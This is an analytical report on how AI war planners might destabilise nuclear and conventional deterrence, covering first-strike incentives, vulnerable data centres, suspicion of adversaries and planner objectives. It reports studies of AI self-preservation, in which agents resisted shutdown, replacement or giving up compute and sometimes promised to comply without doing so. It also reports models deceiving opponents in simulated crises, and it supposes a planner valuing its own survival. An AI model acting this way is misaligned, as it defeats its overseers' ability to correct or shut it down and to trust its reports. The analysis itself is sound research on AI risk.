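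Automated warning is risky partly because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. They would have to use simulations, and the people on duty might trust the resulting system too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated incoming US missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack. An officer who had learned to rely on the system might have passed the warning on.

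AI could also make early warning safer by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders longer to think. A military that distrusted good software would lose that time. Some automation might also reassure a vulnerable state, because uncrewed bombers or submarines that stayed out for months would be harder to destroy than crewed ones that had to return to base, though there would be no one on board to notice a mistake.

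If Horowitz is right, a state that improves its ability to destroy a rival's weapons may push that rival to adopt less reliable controls. Agreements to keep people in charge of launch decisions would help, but he expects the states that feel most vulnerable to be the least willing to sign them.

### When partial erosion is enough

AI could be dangerous even if it didn't make a perfect strike possible. Suppose country B has 100 warheads and would land all of them on country A if it struck first. If A struck first, 60 of B's warheads would survive and hit A. If A cares only about how many warheads land on it, it should wait unless it thinks B is more than 60% likely to attack. If AI improves A's strike so that only ten warheads survive, the threshold falls to 10%. A still has no reason to strike in peacetime, when it expects no attack, but in a crisis it could easily think an attack is more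 than 10% likely.

The calculation assumes that ten warheads do a tenth as much harm as 100. This is close to the view of those who support damage limitation, long the policy of the US government, who say that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. Most academic specialists reply that even a small fraction of Russia's or China's arsenal would be so devastating that the difference hardly matters. If A's planner counts ten warheads as 90% as bad as 100, the threshold is 90%. The designers of an AI war planner would take a side in this old dispute when they chose how to score damage, perhaps without realising it.

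B's position gets worse too. If it waits and A strikes, it keeps ten warheads instead of 60, so it is under pressure to fire before A's weapons arrive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes nuclear powers in this position moving towards hair-trigger alert and having to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Suppose B's warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each night and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack that night is one in a million, an alarm is almost certainly false. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false.

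Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to lead to nuclear war than a planned disarming strike. The fear can arise even if AI hasn't weakened a state's deterrent, since, as Mueller argues, leaders act on what they believe AI can do. Pimpale expects even the prospect of losing their deterrent to lead states to build more weapons and rely more on launch-on-warning. Winter-Levy adds that states may drive their launchers faster, communicate with them less, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these measures makes a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely.

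Whether a state has time for safer measures depends on how quickly its rival improves and whether the state notices. It could see thousands of new satellites going up and start building decoys, but it might see no sign of software that extracts more from images the rival already collects. Pimpale suggests that a state that sees the danger coming might sabotage its rival's AI development instead of protecting its own weapons.

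## When AI planners depend on infrastructure an enemy can destroy

An enemy can attack the computers that run an AI war planner, their power and cooling, and their connection to the forces they serve. If a state would fight much worse without its planner, it faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to act early with a capability that the enemy could soon destroy. The state's dependence on the planner also gives the enemy more to gain from striking first.

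### What a planner needs to keep working

Data centres for the most advanced AI are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes buildings that hold tens of thousands of processors at a known address and draw hundreds of megawatts. According to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), even a 100-megawatt site needs about as much power as Dayton, Ohio.

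An attacker can disable a data centre without reaching the servers. Winter-Levy, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. The electricity supply is another weak point. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University writes that Chinese cyber operatives have already infiltrated the US grid and are preparing to disrupt it during a conflict.

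| What the planner needs | What it is for | How an enemy could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Running the software | Missiles, drones, sabotage or hacking |
| Electricity | Powering the servers | Attacks on the grid or on backup generators |
| Cooling | Keeping the servers from overheating | Damage to chillers or the water supply |
| Network links | Receiving reports and sending out plans | Cutting cables, jamming radio signals |
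| Satellites | Communication, navigation and warning | Jamming, hacking or anti-satellite weapons |
| Sensor feeds | Knowing where forces are | Destroying sensors, using decoys or inserting false data |

An enemy can shut down an AI planner by destroying its data centre, or feed it false data so that it keeps running but gives bad advice. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), which concerns nuclear forces, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most dangerous for escalation. Planning software may also attract attackers when other targets are better defended. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a simulated cyber conflict, an AI agent playing China switched from attacking ports to attacking undefended AI-enabled logistics software, including the data the software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

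A planner may not need a whole data centre. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of processors, but running one copy takes a small fraction of that. Destroying a large site would severely harm a state's AI development, but it would disable the planner only if the military had no copy elsewhere.

### How losing the planner closes the bargaining range

Suppose A's forces in the running example rely on a planner that B can destroy in a first strike. Losing it reduces A's chance of winning when struck first from 0.4 to 0.15. After subtracting the 0.2 cost of war, a surprise attack is worth 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 to B, up from 0.4. B therefore wants at least 65% of the stake while A still wants at least 40%, so no deal can satisfy both. The first-strike advantage has risen from 0.2 to 0.45, which is more than the combined costs of 0.4.

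Suppose A has a fallback, such as a simpler planner at each headquarters, that raises its chance to 0.3. The first-strike advantage falls to 0.3, and a deal is possible again.

| If B strikes first | A's chance of winning | First-strike advantage | A's share in a lasting deal | A should wait if the chance of an attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's planner survives | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |
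| A loses it and has no fallback | 0.15 | 0.45 | none | 22% |
| A loses it and has a fallback | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 33% |

The last column assumes that the two sides currently split the stake evenly and would have even odds if both attacked simultaneously. It shows the use-it-or-lose-it pressure on A. Without a fallback, A should strike once it thinks B is more than 22% likely to attack, even though a surprise attack is worth no more to A than it would be with a fallback. B can work this out too, which adds to the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

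Partial protection of A's planner can be enough to keep a deal possible. If B's first strike has an 80% chance of destroying the planner, A wins 20% of the time on average when struck first, and only one deal remains possible, in which A gets exactly 40%. Lowering B's chance below 80% widens the range of possible deals.

If B also depends on a planner that A can destroy, A's chance of winning when it strikes first rises to 0.85. The first-strike advantage is then 0.7, and war would have to inflict losses of at least 0.35 on each side to keep the peace. Two states with vulnerable planners are in a worse position than two with vulnerable cities, because deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate, and a first strike on a planner takes away much of that ability.

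### Stronger and more tempting to attack

Militaries accept this weakness because computers make them much better at fighting. Schneider called the result the capability/vulnerability paradox in a 2019 article on military revolutions and the onset of war. Instability depends on how heavily a military relies on a new capability and on how easily its enemies can exploit the weaknesses that come with it. Greater centralisation and dependence on data make the problem worse.

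CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) makes an earlier version of the argument and explains why both sides might want to attack first. The weaker state expects to lose unless it cripples the stronger one's networks at the start. The stronger state knows this and may attack first to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks, even though it would easily win a war in which those networks survived.

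The SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile, is one example. Its advertised chance of destroying its target is 50% with the original analogue radar and 72% to 99% with a digital upgrade. But the upgraded radar connects to networks and runs software that an enemy can attack. Its crews also need less training, so they may not notice when someone has manipulated the display or know how to carry on without it. Officers who leave most of their planning to an AI could lose their skills in a similar way, which would weaken the state's fallback without anyone intending it.

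Suppose A's planner raises its chance of winning with a first strike from 0.6 to 0.7, but A's chance still falls to 0.15 if B destroys the planner first. A surprise attack is now worth 50% of the stake to A and 65% to B. These add up to 115%, so no peaceful split can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. The planner makes A's military better but peace harder to keep. CNAS considers the most stable arrangement to be a military that uses digital technology but can still fight without it.

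Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after a US oil embargo threatened to immobilise its navy. This is only a loose precedent for a state with a vulnerable AI planner, because Japan's oil was running out gradually, whereas such a state fears losing its planner in a single night.

Evidence from cyberattacks is more reassuring. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews past cases, wargames and survey experiments, and reports that cyber operations do not correlate with more violent crises. This may be because their physical effects are usually small and temporary, or because people react less emotionally to them than to other uses of force. Neither explanation would apply to a missile attack on a data centre, and the first would not apply to a cyberattack that disabled a whole army's planning.

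### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran attacked commercial data centres in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing the country. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS is the largest cloud computing company. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a company that runs very large data centres for many customers).

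AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance protects them from the same fire but not from the same drone campaign. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. They damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting did more damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, although Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures.

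In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that most customers of the UAE sites had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers without a copy elsewhere could lose everything they had stored.

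Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. Kahn reports that the military does run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work. Iran attacked after the war had started, so the episode shows that a state at war will target computing it associates with enemy planning, but not that vulnerable computing can cause a war.

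When a data centre serves both civilian and military customers, a government may think of it as the place where its banks keep their records, while its enemy thinks of it as part of a military headquarters. An attack meant to disable an AI planner could then look to the government like the start of a campaign against civilians.

### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear systems

A similar confusion over nuclear systems would be far more dangerous. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen examined how a conventional war could unintentionally threaten a state's nuclear forces. Leaders who feared losing those forces might then use them.

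James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, extended the argument to satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for instance, would detect a nuclear attack on the United States and also help defend Europe against conventional missiles. Russia might attack them so that its conventional missiles could get through. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

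Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning". It also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state acts because it fears that attacks on its command systems will soon leave it unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war. Even an attack that only delays the victim's warnings and orders can look like the first stage of a disarming strike, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*.

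In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expects the risk to grow. Since the Cold War, the United States has cut backups in its nuclear command system to save money, and it relies more on equipment that also serves conventional forces. New conventional weapons can add to the risk. If early-warning satellites are the best way to detect a new US conventional missile, Russia will use them for conventional defence as well, and the United States will have a reason to attack them.

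An AI planner could have the same effect. If it uses data from early-warning satellites to direct a conventional campaign, an enemy that wants to blind the planner has to attack the nuclear warning system. Giving the planner its own satellites would avoid this, but would make them a clearer target. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* finds the same trade-off in nuclear networks. Sharing systems raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. A separate network with a few large hubs is the most tempting to attack deliberately, because the attacker knows what it will hit. A separate network with many small nodes is the most resilient, but the least efficient and the most expensive.

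The danger also depends on when a state plans to retaliate. Acton notes that China appears to be considering a policy of launching its missiles while an attack is still under way. With such a policy, an attack on its warning systems would strongly pressure its leaders to fire before they lost their missiles. A state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating depends less on what happens in the first minutes.

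### What an automated planner might add

A human general staff also worries about losing its headquarters, but an automated planner could respond to that danger in ways that are harder to check. It may forecast the effects of its own loss, which is part of its job. That forecast depends on its estimate of how much it contributes. Suppose A's officers could win 30% of the time without the planner if B struck first, but the planner estimates 15%. If B is 25% likely to attack, the planner will recommend striking first when A should wait. Officers who have never fought without the planner may find its estimate hard to dispute.

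The planner may also prepare for its own loss, for example by recommending that junior commanders be given authority to attack on their own. Delegating this authority makes accidents more likely, as delegating launch authority does for nuclear powers.

More worryingly, a planner might give weight to its own survival, which would make it more willing to start a war. Suppose it counts its own destruction as an additional loss of 0.2 and expects to survive any war in which A strikes before being hit. In the case without a fallback, it would recommend striking once it estimated that B was about 15% likely to attack, instead of 22%.

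*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current AI agents show self-preservation, defined as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The definition covers only behaviour, not intent. In each of 142 simulated scenarios, a person gave the agent a decision to make about itself. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. Rates by model ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By type of decision, the rate was highest, at 69%, when the agent had to decide whether to give up access or computing power.

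Agents often appeared to be protecting their task. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10% of runs. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An AI war planner could reason similarly without any drive to survive. If it is told to win a war and expects its side to lose without it, it has a reason to stay online.

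The benchmark can't show how often military planners would behave like this. Its agents were coding agents, personal assistants and the like, working with simulated tools. A single model played all the humans, who said nothing after handing over the decision, whereas real officers could object or shut the planner down. More fundamentally, Zhang and colleagues studied conflicts between an agent and the person it works for, but when an enemy threatens to destroy a planner, the planner's own government also wants it to survive. The planner might then advise striking first out of loyalty, self-preservation or both, and the advice would look the same in each case.

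The results are more relevant to whether a planner would let its own side take it offline, for instance to repair it or switch to a simpler system in a crisis. In 35% of the runs with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step its user needed and never did. Officers would therefore have to check that a planner had handed over control. A working fallback may also make the planner less likely to resist. When the scenarios made the work less likely to fail without the agent, the number of cases in which agents cited the task fell by about half.

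### Ways to survive the first blow

A state could spread its planner over several sites. If B has a 95% chance of destroying each one and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 81% with four sites and 77% with five. A deal becomes possible below 80%, so five sites would be enough. This works only if a single surviving site can run the planner and the sites don't all depend on the same power station, cable or software.

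American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends building more data centres for this reason and setting federal standards for their physical and cyber security. Building sites abroad would add distance but bring other dangers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments need to decide which kinds of AI work can go in which countries, and on what conditions, before today's investments become too expensive to reverse.

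Hardening makes each site more difficult to destroy. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering underground data centres. Concrete protects servers better than it protects cooling equipment, which has to release its heat somewhere. It does nothing against hackers, so a planner also needs defences like those in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which include strict internal partitions and devices that let data flow in only one direction.

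The most direct remedy is a local fallback, such as a smaller model on a headquarters' own servers, or officers who can plan with maps and radios. It has to exist before the war, since AWS still had no date for restoring its services six months after the Gulf strikes. CNAS warns that keeping older methods alive is expensive and takes training time away from more effective ones. But a fallback can make A safer even if it weakens A's attack. Suppose the lost training lowers A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.6 to 0.55, while the fallback gives A a 0.3 chance if it is struck first. The first-strike advantage is then only 0.25, and any share between 35% and 50% for A keeps the peace.

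Forces also need orders that still apply when they lose contact with the planner. Suppose links fail for ordinary reasons on one day in 100, and the daily chance of an enemy attack in a crisis is one in 1,000. A unit that loses contact is then about ten times as likely to have a technical fault as to be at war. If its orders were to attack whenever contact failed, most of those faults would start wars. Ordering the unit to defend itself, hold its position and try other channels would protect much of its fighting power at far less risk.

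Frelinger and Mueller apply similar thinking to the whole race for advanced AI. Their Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It calls for a more resilient AI industry, which would leave an attacker with less to gain and which the United States could build without a rival's agreement. In the bargaining model, resilience raises A's chance of winning when struck first but doesn't change its chance as the attacker, so B has less reason to attack and no new reason to fear an attack by A. The other half of the strategy, countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, is less clearly reassuring because some defences would also protect a state that had attacked first.

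A fallback deters B only if B knows about it, but publishing the location of the backup servers would help B destroy them. A could instead hold a large exercise with its planner switched off and let B watch.

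## When the adversary is believed to be irrational

Letting B watch an exercise deters B only if B acts on what it learns. A planner may doubt that an adversary it considers irrational will do so, but "irrational" can mean several things. The adversary may have unusual aims, make mistakes, or attack no matter what A offers or threatens. Only the last of these directly defeats deterrence.

### Unusual aims and mistakes

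Suppose B's leaders in the running example are fanatics who care so little about casualties that war lowers B's payoff by only 0.05 instead of 0.2. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to B, so B wants at least 55% of the stake. A still wants at least 40%, so both would accept a deal that gives A between 40% and 45%. Even if war didn't lower B's payoff at all, a 40–60 split would keep the peace. B gets better terms than a more cautious state would, but it still responds to offers, and A can still deter it by threatening something it values.

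Outsiders can find it hard to tell what a leader values. According to *It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff, 2026), leaders want money and power, but they also care about status, grievances, reputation and legacy, which are harder to measure. A planner that scores outcomes only by territory and money could mistake a leader defending his honour for one who cannot reason.

Some mistakes also leave room for a deal. If B overestimates its chance of winning a surprise attack by ten percentage points, it wants 50% of the stake instead of 40%, so an even split still satisfies it. If B overestimates by 20 points, A would have to give it 60%. Better information might correct the error and let A concede less. But other mistakes, such as a false alarm, can cause an attack that no offer would have prevented. The probability of these mistakes belongs in q, the suspected probability that B will attack regardless.

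### How much suspicion peace can survive

Suppose A has a share x of the stake. If A waits, it keeps x with probability 1 − q. With probability q, B attacks first, and A can expect only p_s − c_A. If A attacks now, it expects p_f − c_A. A therefore waits only if

(1 − q)x + q(p_s − c_A) ≥ p_f − c_A,

which rearranges to

x ≥ (p_f − q × p_s) / (1 − q) − c_A.

When q is zero, this is the familiar condition that A's share must be worth at least as much as a surprise attack. As q rises, A needs a larger share, because it is less likely to keep what it has. If both sides are equally suspicious, the shares they need grow together, as they do here for the running example (p_f = 0.6, p_s = 0.4).

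| Suspicion on each side, q | Least share each side will accept | Both demands added together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 42% | 84% |
| 20% | 45% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 97% |
| One third | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 53% | 107% |
| 50% | 60% | 120% |

Above one third, no split satisfies both sides, even if both are in fact rational and would have kept the peace. With the same numbers, the limit in Schelling's model of surprise attack is one half. The limit is lower here because A always strikes first if it attacks, which makes attacking more tempting. In Schelling's model, both sides choose at the same moment, so A may attack just as B does and have only even odds.

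If only A is suspicious, B can calm it with a better offer, and peace remains possible until q reaches 50%. A concession by A helps much less. It may satisfy a rational B, but it doesn't change the chance that B will attack regardless, and it leaves A with less to lose by striking first. A harsher threat may also persuade a rational B to accept a smaller share, but it doesn't deter a B that would attack regardless.

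Suspicion is harmless when there is no first-strike advantage. If p_f and p_s are equal, q cancels out of the formula, because even if A expects an attack, it gains nothing by going first and may as well wait in case it is wrong. If the first-strike advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.3, an even split holds only while q is below about 14%.

### Why a rational state might act crazy

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) showed that a small suspicion that an adversary is crazy can cause far more war than crazy leaders would cause by themselves. In its simplest example, A can attack B or leave it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender, which is worth 1 to B, or retaliate. A rational A would respond to retaliation by agreeing to an armistice, which is worth 1.1 to B. A crazy A always attacks, and responds to retaliation with total war, which is worth 0 to B. If B knew that A was rational,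 B would retaliate against any attack, so A would not attack.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is crazy. A rational A can't always keep the peace, because B would then assume that any attacker was crazy and would surrender, which would make attacking worthwhile. It can't always attack either, because B would still be 99% sure that A was rational, and so would retaliate. In equilibrium, a rational A attacks about 10% of the time, and B retaliates against about 91% of attacks. The chance of war is about 10%, and roughly nine in ten wars are between two rational states.

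The effect depends on how close B is to giving in. If an armistice were worth 2 to B instead of 1.1, B would fight back unless it thought the attacker was at least 50% likely to be crazy. A rational A would therefore rarely bluff, and the chance of war would be only about 1%.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either side may be crazy and the two can bargain after an attack. In an example where each side is 99% likely to be rational, about three-quarters of wars are between rational states. Each state has a reason to pretend to be crazy, since a reputation for craziness may win it a better settlement. Each also has a reason to stand firm, since giving in easily would encourage the other to pretend more often.

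When both sides are very likely to be rational, these motives offset each other, and a state gains nothing on average by pretending to be crazy. Pretending starts to help once others already think the state is fairly likely to be crazy. If the adversary is likely enough to be crazy, a rational state does better by not attacking.

The crazy attacker in this model stops if it gets what it wants, so a rational state can gain by pretending to be crazy. No state would gain by imitating an adversary that attacks no matter what its victim does, since the victim would have no reason to surrender. An AI war planner that sees a rival making wild threats to extract a concession should therefore suspect a bluff. Even an actual attack, in the simple example, raises the chance that A is crazy from 1% to only about 9%.

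### The madman theory

The madman theory holds that a leader who seems mad can make threats that would otherwise be hard to believe. Daniel Ellsberg, a US nuclear strategist, set it out in a 1959 lecture. He argued that if war would hurt a blackmailer's victim more than 100 times as much as conceding, a 1% chance that the blackmailer would start one can be enough to make the victim give in. Schelling also thought that being rational could be a handicap in a conflict. According to Fortune (2026), observers used the theory to make sense of apparently irrational behaviour, but some leaders then adopted it as a strategy. Ellsberg told the political scientist Roseanne McManus that he had meant it as a warning about America's adversaries.

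President Nixon tried the strategy in October 1969, hoping that the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to negotiate. He sent 18 B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union. *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) reports that Moscow eventually noticed Nixon's nuclear alert but could not tell what he wanted. Soviet leaders may have thought the alert was about their border conflict with China.

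Seitz and Talmadge see two difficulties besides confusing signals. Few leaders behave erratically enough to convince others that they are mad. Those who do cannot easily assure an adversary that they will stop if it complies. A suspect has good reason to obey a police officer who says "stop or I'll shoot", but much less if the officer might shoot anyway.

McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, argues that the effect of apparent madness depends on how many issues it covers. A leader with extreme aims on one issue can make credible threats about it, and an adversary can give way without expecting endless further demands. A leader with extreme aims on every issue can make equally credible threats, but their promise of peace afterwards is much less credible.

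| How adversaries see the leader | Predicted effect on the leader's bargaining | McManus's case |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Helpful | Hitler in the 1938 Sudetenland crisis |
| Acts on emotion when provoked | Potentially helpful | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis |
| Extreme aims on every issue | Harmful | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration |
| Acts on moods or delusions without provocation | Harmful | Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

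The US bombing of Libya in 1986 and invasion of Iraq in 2003 fit the prediction, although McManus cautions that other factors also shaped these outcomes. The dangerous belief for a planner is that a leader's aggression has no limits. If war will come whatever A does, A may prefer to fight before the leader grows stronger.

The statistical evidence is mostly against the theory. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2021) ran the first large test, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. Deterrence was more likely to fail for leaders with such reputations, and the reputation rarely helped them in a crisis. A slight reputation for madness may help, according to a passage from McManus quoted in a commentary on a Tufts University website.

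In April 2026 President Trump threatened that Iran's "whole civilization will die tonight", and a two-week ceasefire followed. Washington Monthly (2026) denies that this was a success, because the ceasefire was meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the US bombing began. Scholars in All Rise News' *'Madman Theory' Fallacy* add that extreme threats don't get an enemy to negotiate if the leader making them seems crazy by disposition. The ceasefire is weak evidence either way, since weeks of fighting had also given both governments reasons to stop.

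### How a planner could overestimate the danger

Worst-case assumptions are one way an AI war planner could reach the one-third limit without facing an adversary that would attack regardless. Suppose intelligence agencies put q between 5% and 45%. A planner that used the midpoint, 25%, would wait, but one that used the top of the range would attack. Designers may prefer the worst-case estimate because it looks cautious and they expect more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm. When striking first is an option, however, that estimate leads to the more aggressive plan.

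The planner could also calculate the risk over the wrong period. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 5% a year, it is about 40% over ten years. A planner that treated the decade as one decision would strike now, ignoring the ten years of peace that might have followed and the option of reconsidering each year.

Biased source material could have a larger effect. Much of what a planner reads about a hostile leader comes from that leader's enemies. Suppose 2% of hostile leaders would attack whatever anyone offered them, and newspapers call 90% of these leaders mad, but also 20% of the others. A leader whom the newspapers call mad then has only about an 8% chance of being one who would attack regardless. If the planner finds three articles that repeat the same source and treats them as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 65%.

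Language models may also learn different associations from training data in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether these associations can strengthen restraint in nuclear decisions, and cites earlier work in which the same models made different value judgements when prompted in Arabic and in English. If a planner's view of an adversary changes when officers translate the briefing, part of its q comes from the language rather than the adversary.

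Deception can raise q by making a rational adversary look erratic. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models predicted their opponents' moves, reasoned about their opponents' reasoning, and deliberately signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. Gemini 3 Flash was willing to deceive throughout. A planner that sees its opponent say one thing and do another could conclude that the opponent cannot keep to a plan, when it is carefully following one. A third state that wanted a war could also raise q, for example by forging orders that made one side look out of control.

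An opaque AI on the other side makes these errors harder to correct. A planner can compare a human leader's threats with decades of speeches and past crises. A rival's AI may have no such record, and a software update could make last month's behaviour a poor guide. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested agents built on language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The agents typically defected, but cooperated more the more similar they were told the other agent was. Two enemy planners might be quite similar, perhaps even built on the same model, yet have no reliable way to know it. A state could also fake similarity to make its rival lower its guard.

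### How language models judge their opponents

Most evidence on whom these models consider rational comes from simple games. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to 0, the right choice if everyone reasons perfectly.

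Each model played 50 times against opponents that the prompt described as humans, 50 times against "other AI models", and 50 times against "AI models like you", for a total of 4,200 trials. Twenty-one of the 28 models guessed differently depending on the opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either group of AIs. Their average guess was slightly lower against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. Kim interprets this pattern as the models ranking themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The remaining seven models, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction between opponents or showed odd patterns.

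People seem to make a similar assumption about AI. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies comparing people with language models, cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

A guess of 20 against humans is sensible because people usually reason only one or two steps in this game, so the results don't show that the models unfairly dismiss people. The belief would be dangerous if a planner carried it over to war. Someone who reasons two steps ahead may misjudge a threat, but that doesn't mean they will attack no matter what they are offered. A planner could also make the opposite error and trust a rival AI to be rational when it is malfunctioning. Kim notes that the findings come from a single game and may depend on the wording of the prompts.

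Language models can update their view of an opponent from its behaviour. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected nearly 32,000 moves from seven tournaments, each with a short written rationale. In most of the rationales, the models formed some hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from its past moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponents with more sophistication than people did in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

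Other results on forgiveness and flexibility are less encouraging. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4, now an old model, tended not to forgive an opponent for a single defection. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that language models used human rules of thumb but applied them more rigidly than people do and were less sensitive to changes in the game. An unforgiving planner might treat one stray missile as proof that the adversary would never keep a deal.

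Today's models are much stronger than those in most of these experiments, and may adapt better. But a rock-paper-scissors player gets hundreds of chances to learn about the same opponent, while a nuclear crisis may give only one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) includes interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight and empathy. People often misread intentions too, so it would be more useful to compare a planner's estimates of q with those of experienced analysts. This would be hard because the true value of q is rarely known, even after a crisis has ended.

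### Deterrence, defence and leaders called mad

Adversaries have deterred many leaders whom they considered irrational. Nixon, then vice president, was impressed by Khrushchev's threats over Berlin but concluded that they were a bluff, as Seitz and Talmadge recount. The United States stayed in West Berlin and the Soviet Union did not attack. In the early 1960s, US officials worried about Mao Zedong, who had called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, and discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test. They decided against it, and China has never used a nuclear weapon. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, but not against US-led forces in 1991, after Washington threatened severe retaliation.

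These leaders may have had other reasons to hold back. Still, the cases show that a reputation for madness is a poor guide to whether someone will attack regardless. If US planners had believed that reputation, they might have started an unnecessary war with China.

The British misjudged Hitler in a different way. Neville Chamberlain called him "half mad" in September 1938, but told the cabinet after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". According to McManus, British officials thought Hitler weighed consequences but had extreme aims, and they gave him the Sudetenland partly because they hoped he wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. They were more or less right that he could calculate, but their misjudgment of his aims was disastrous. An AI planner that assesses only whether an adversary is rational could make the same mistake.

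When a planner can't tell whether the adversary is irrational, defending is often better than attacking. Suppose A thinks B is 40% likely to attack regardless. If peace means an even split of the stake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 to A, slightly less than the 0.4 it expects from a surprise attack. If better defences raise A's chance of winning when struck first from 0.4 to 0.5, waiting is worth 0.42. A should then build the defences instead of attacking, as long as they cost less than 0.02 of the stake. They also help deter a rational B, so they are useful whether or not B is irrational. An attack would make war certain, even though A thinks B is 60% likely to keep the peace.

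## When the objective ignores losses on the planner's own side

Better defences make waiting the right choice only for a planner that counts its own side's losses in a war. In the last example, waiting behind stronger defences was worth 0.42 to A and a surprise attack was worth 0.4. If A's planner leaves out the 0.2 that A would lose in a war, it values waiting at 0.5 and attacking at 0.6, so it recommends the attack even though A would still suffer the loss.

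### Adding the loss weight to the model

Multiplying each side's cost of war by its planner's loss weight, w (how much of its own side's losses the planner counts), changes the condition for a lasting deal to

p_f − w_A × c_A ≤ x ≤ p_s + w_B × c_B.

No split can satisfy this if the first-strike advantage exceeds w_A × c_A + w_B × c_B. In the running example, the advantage is 0.2 and each side loses 0.2 in a war, so the two loss weights must add up to at least 1.

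| A's loss weight | B's loss weight | A's share in a lasting deal, with a first-strike advantage of 0.2 | A's share in a lasting deal, with no first-strike advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | exactly 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
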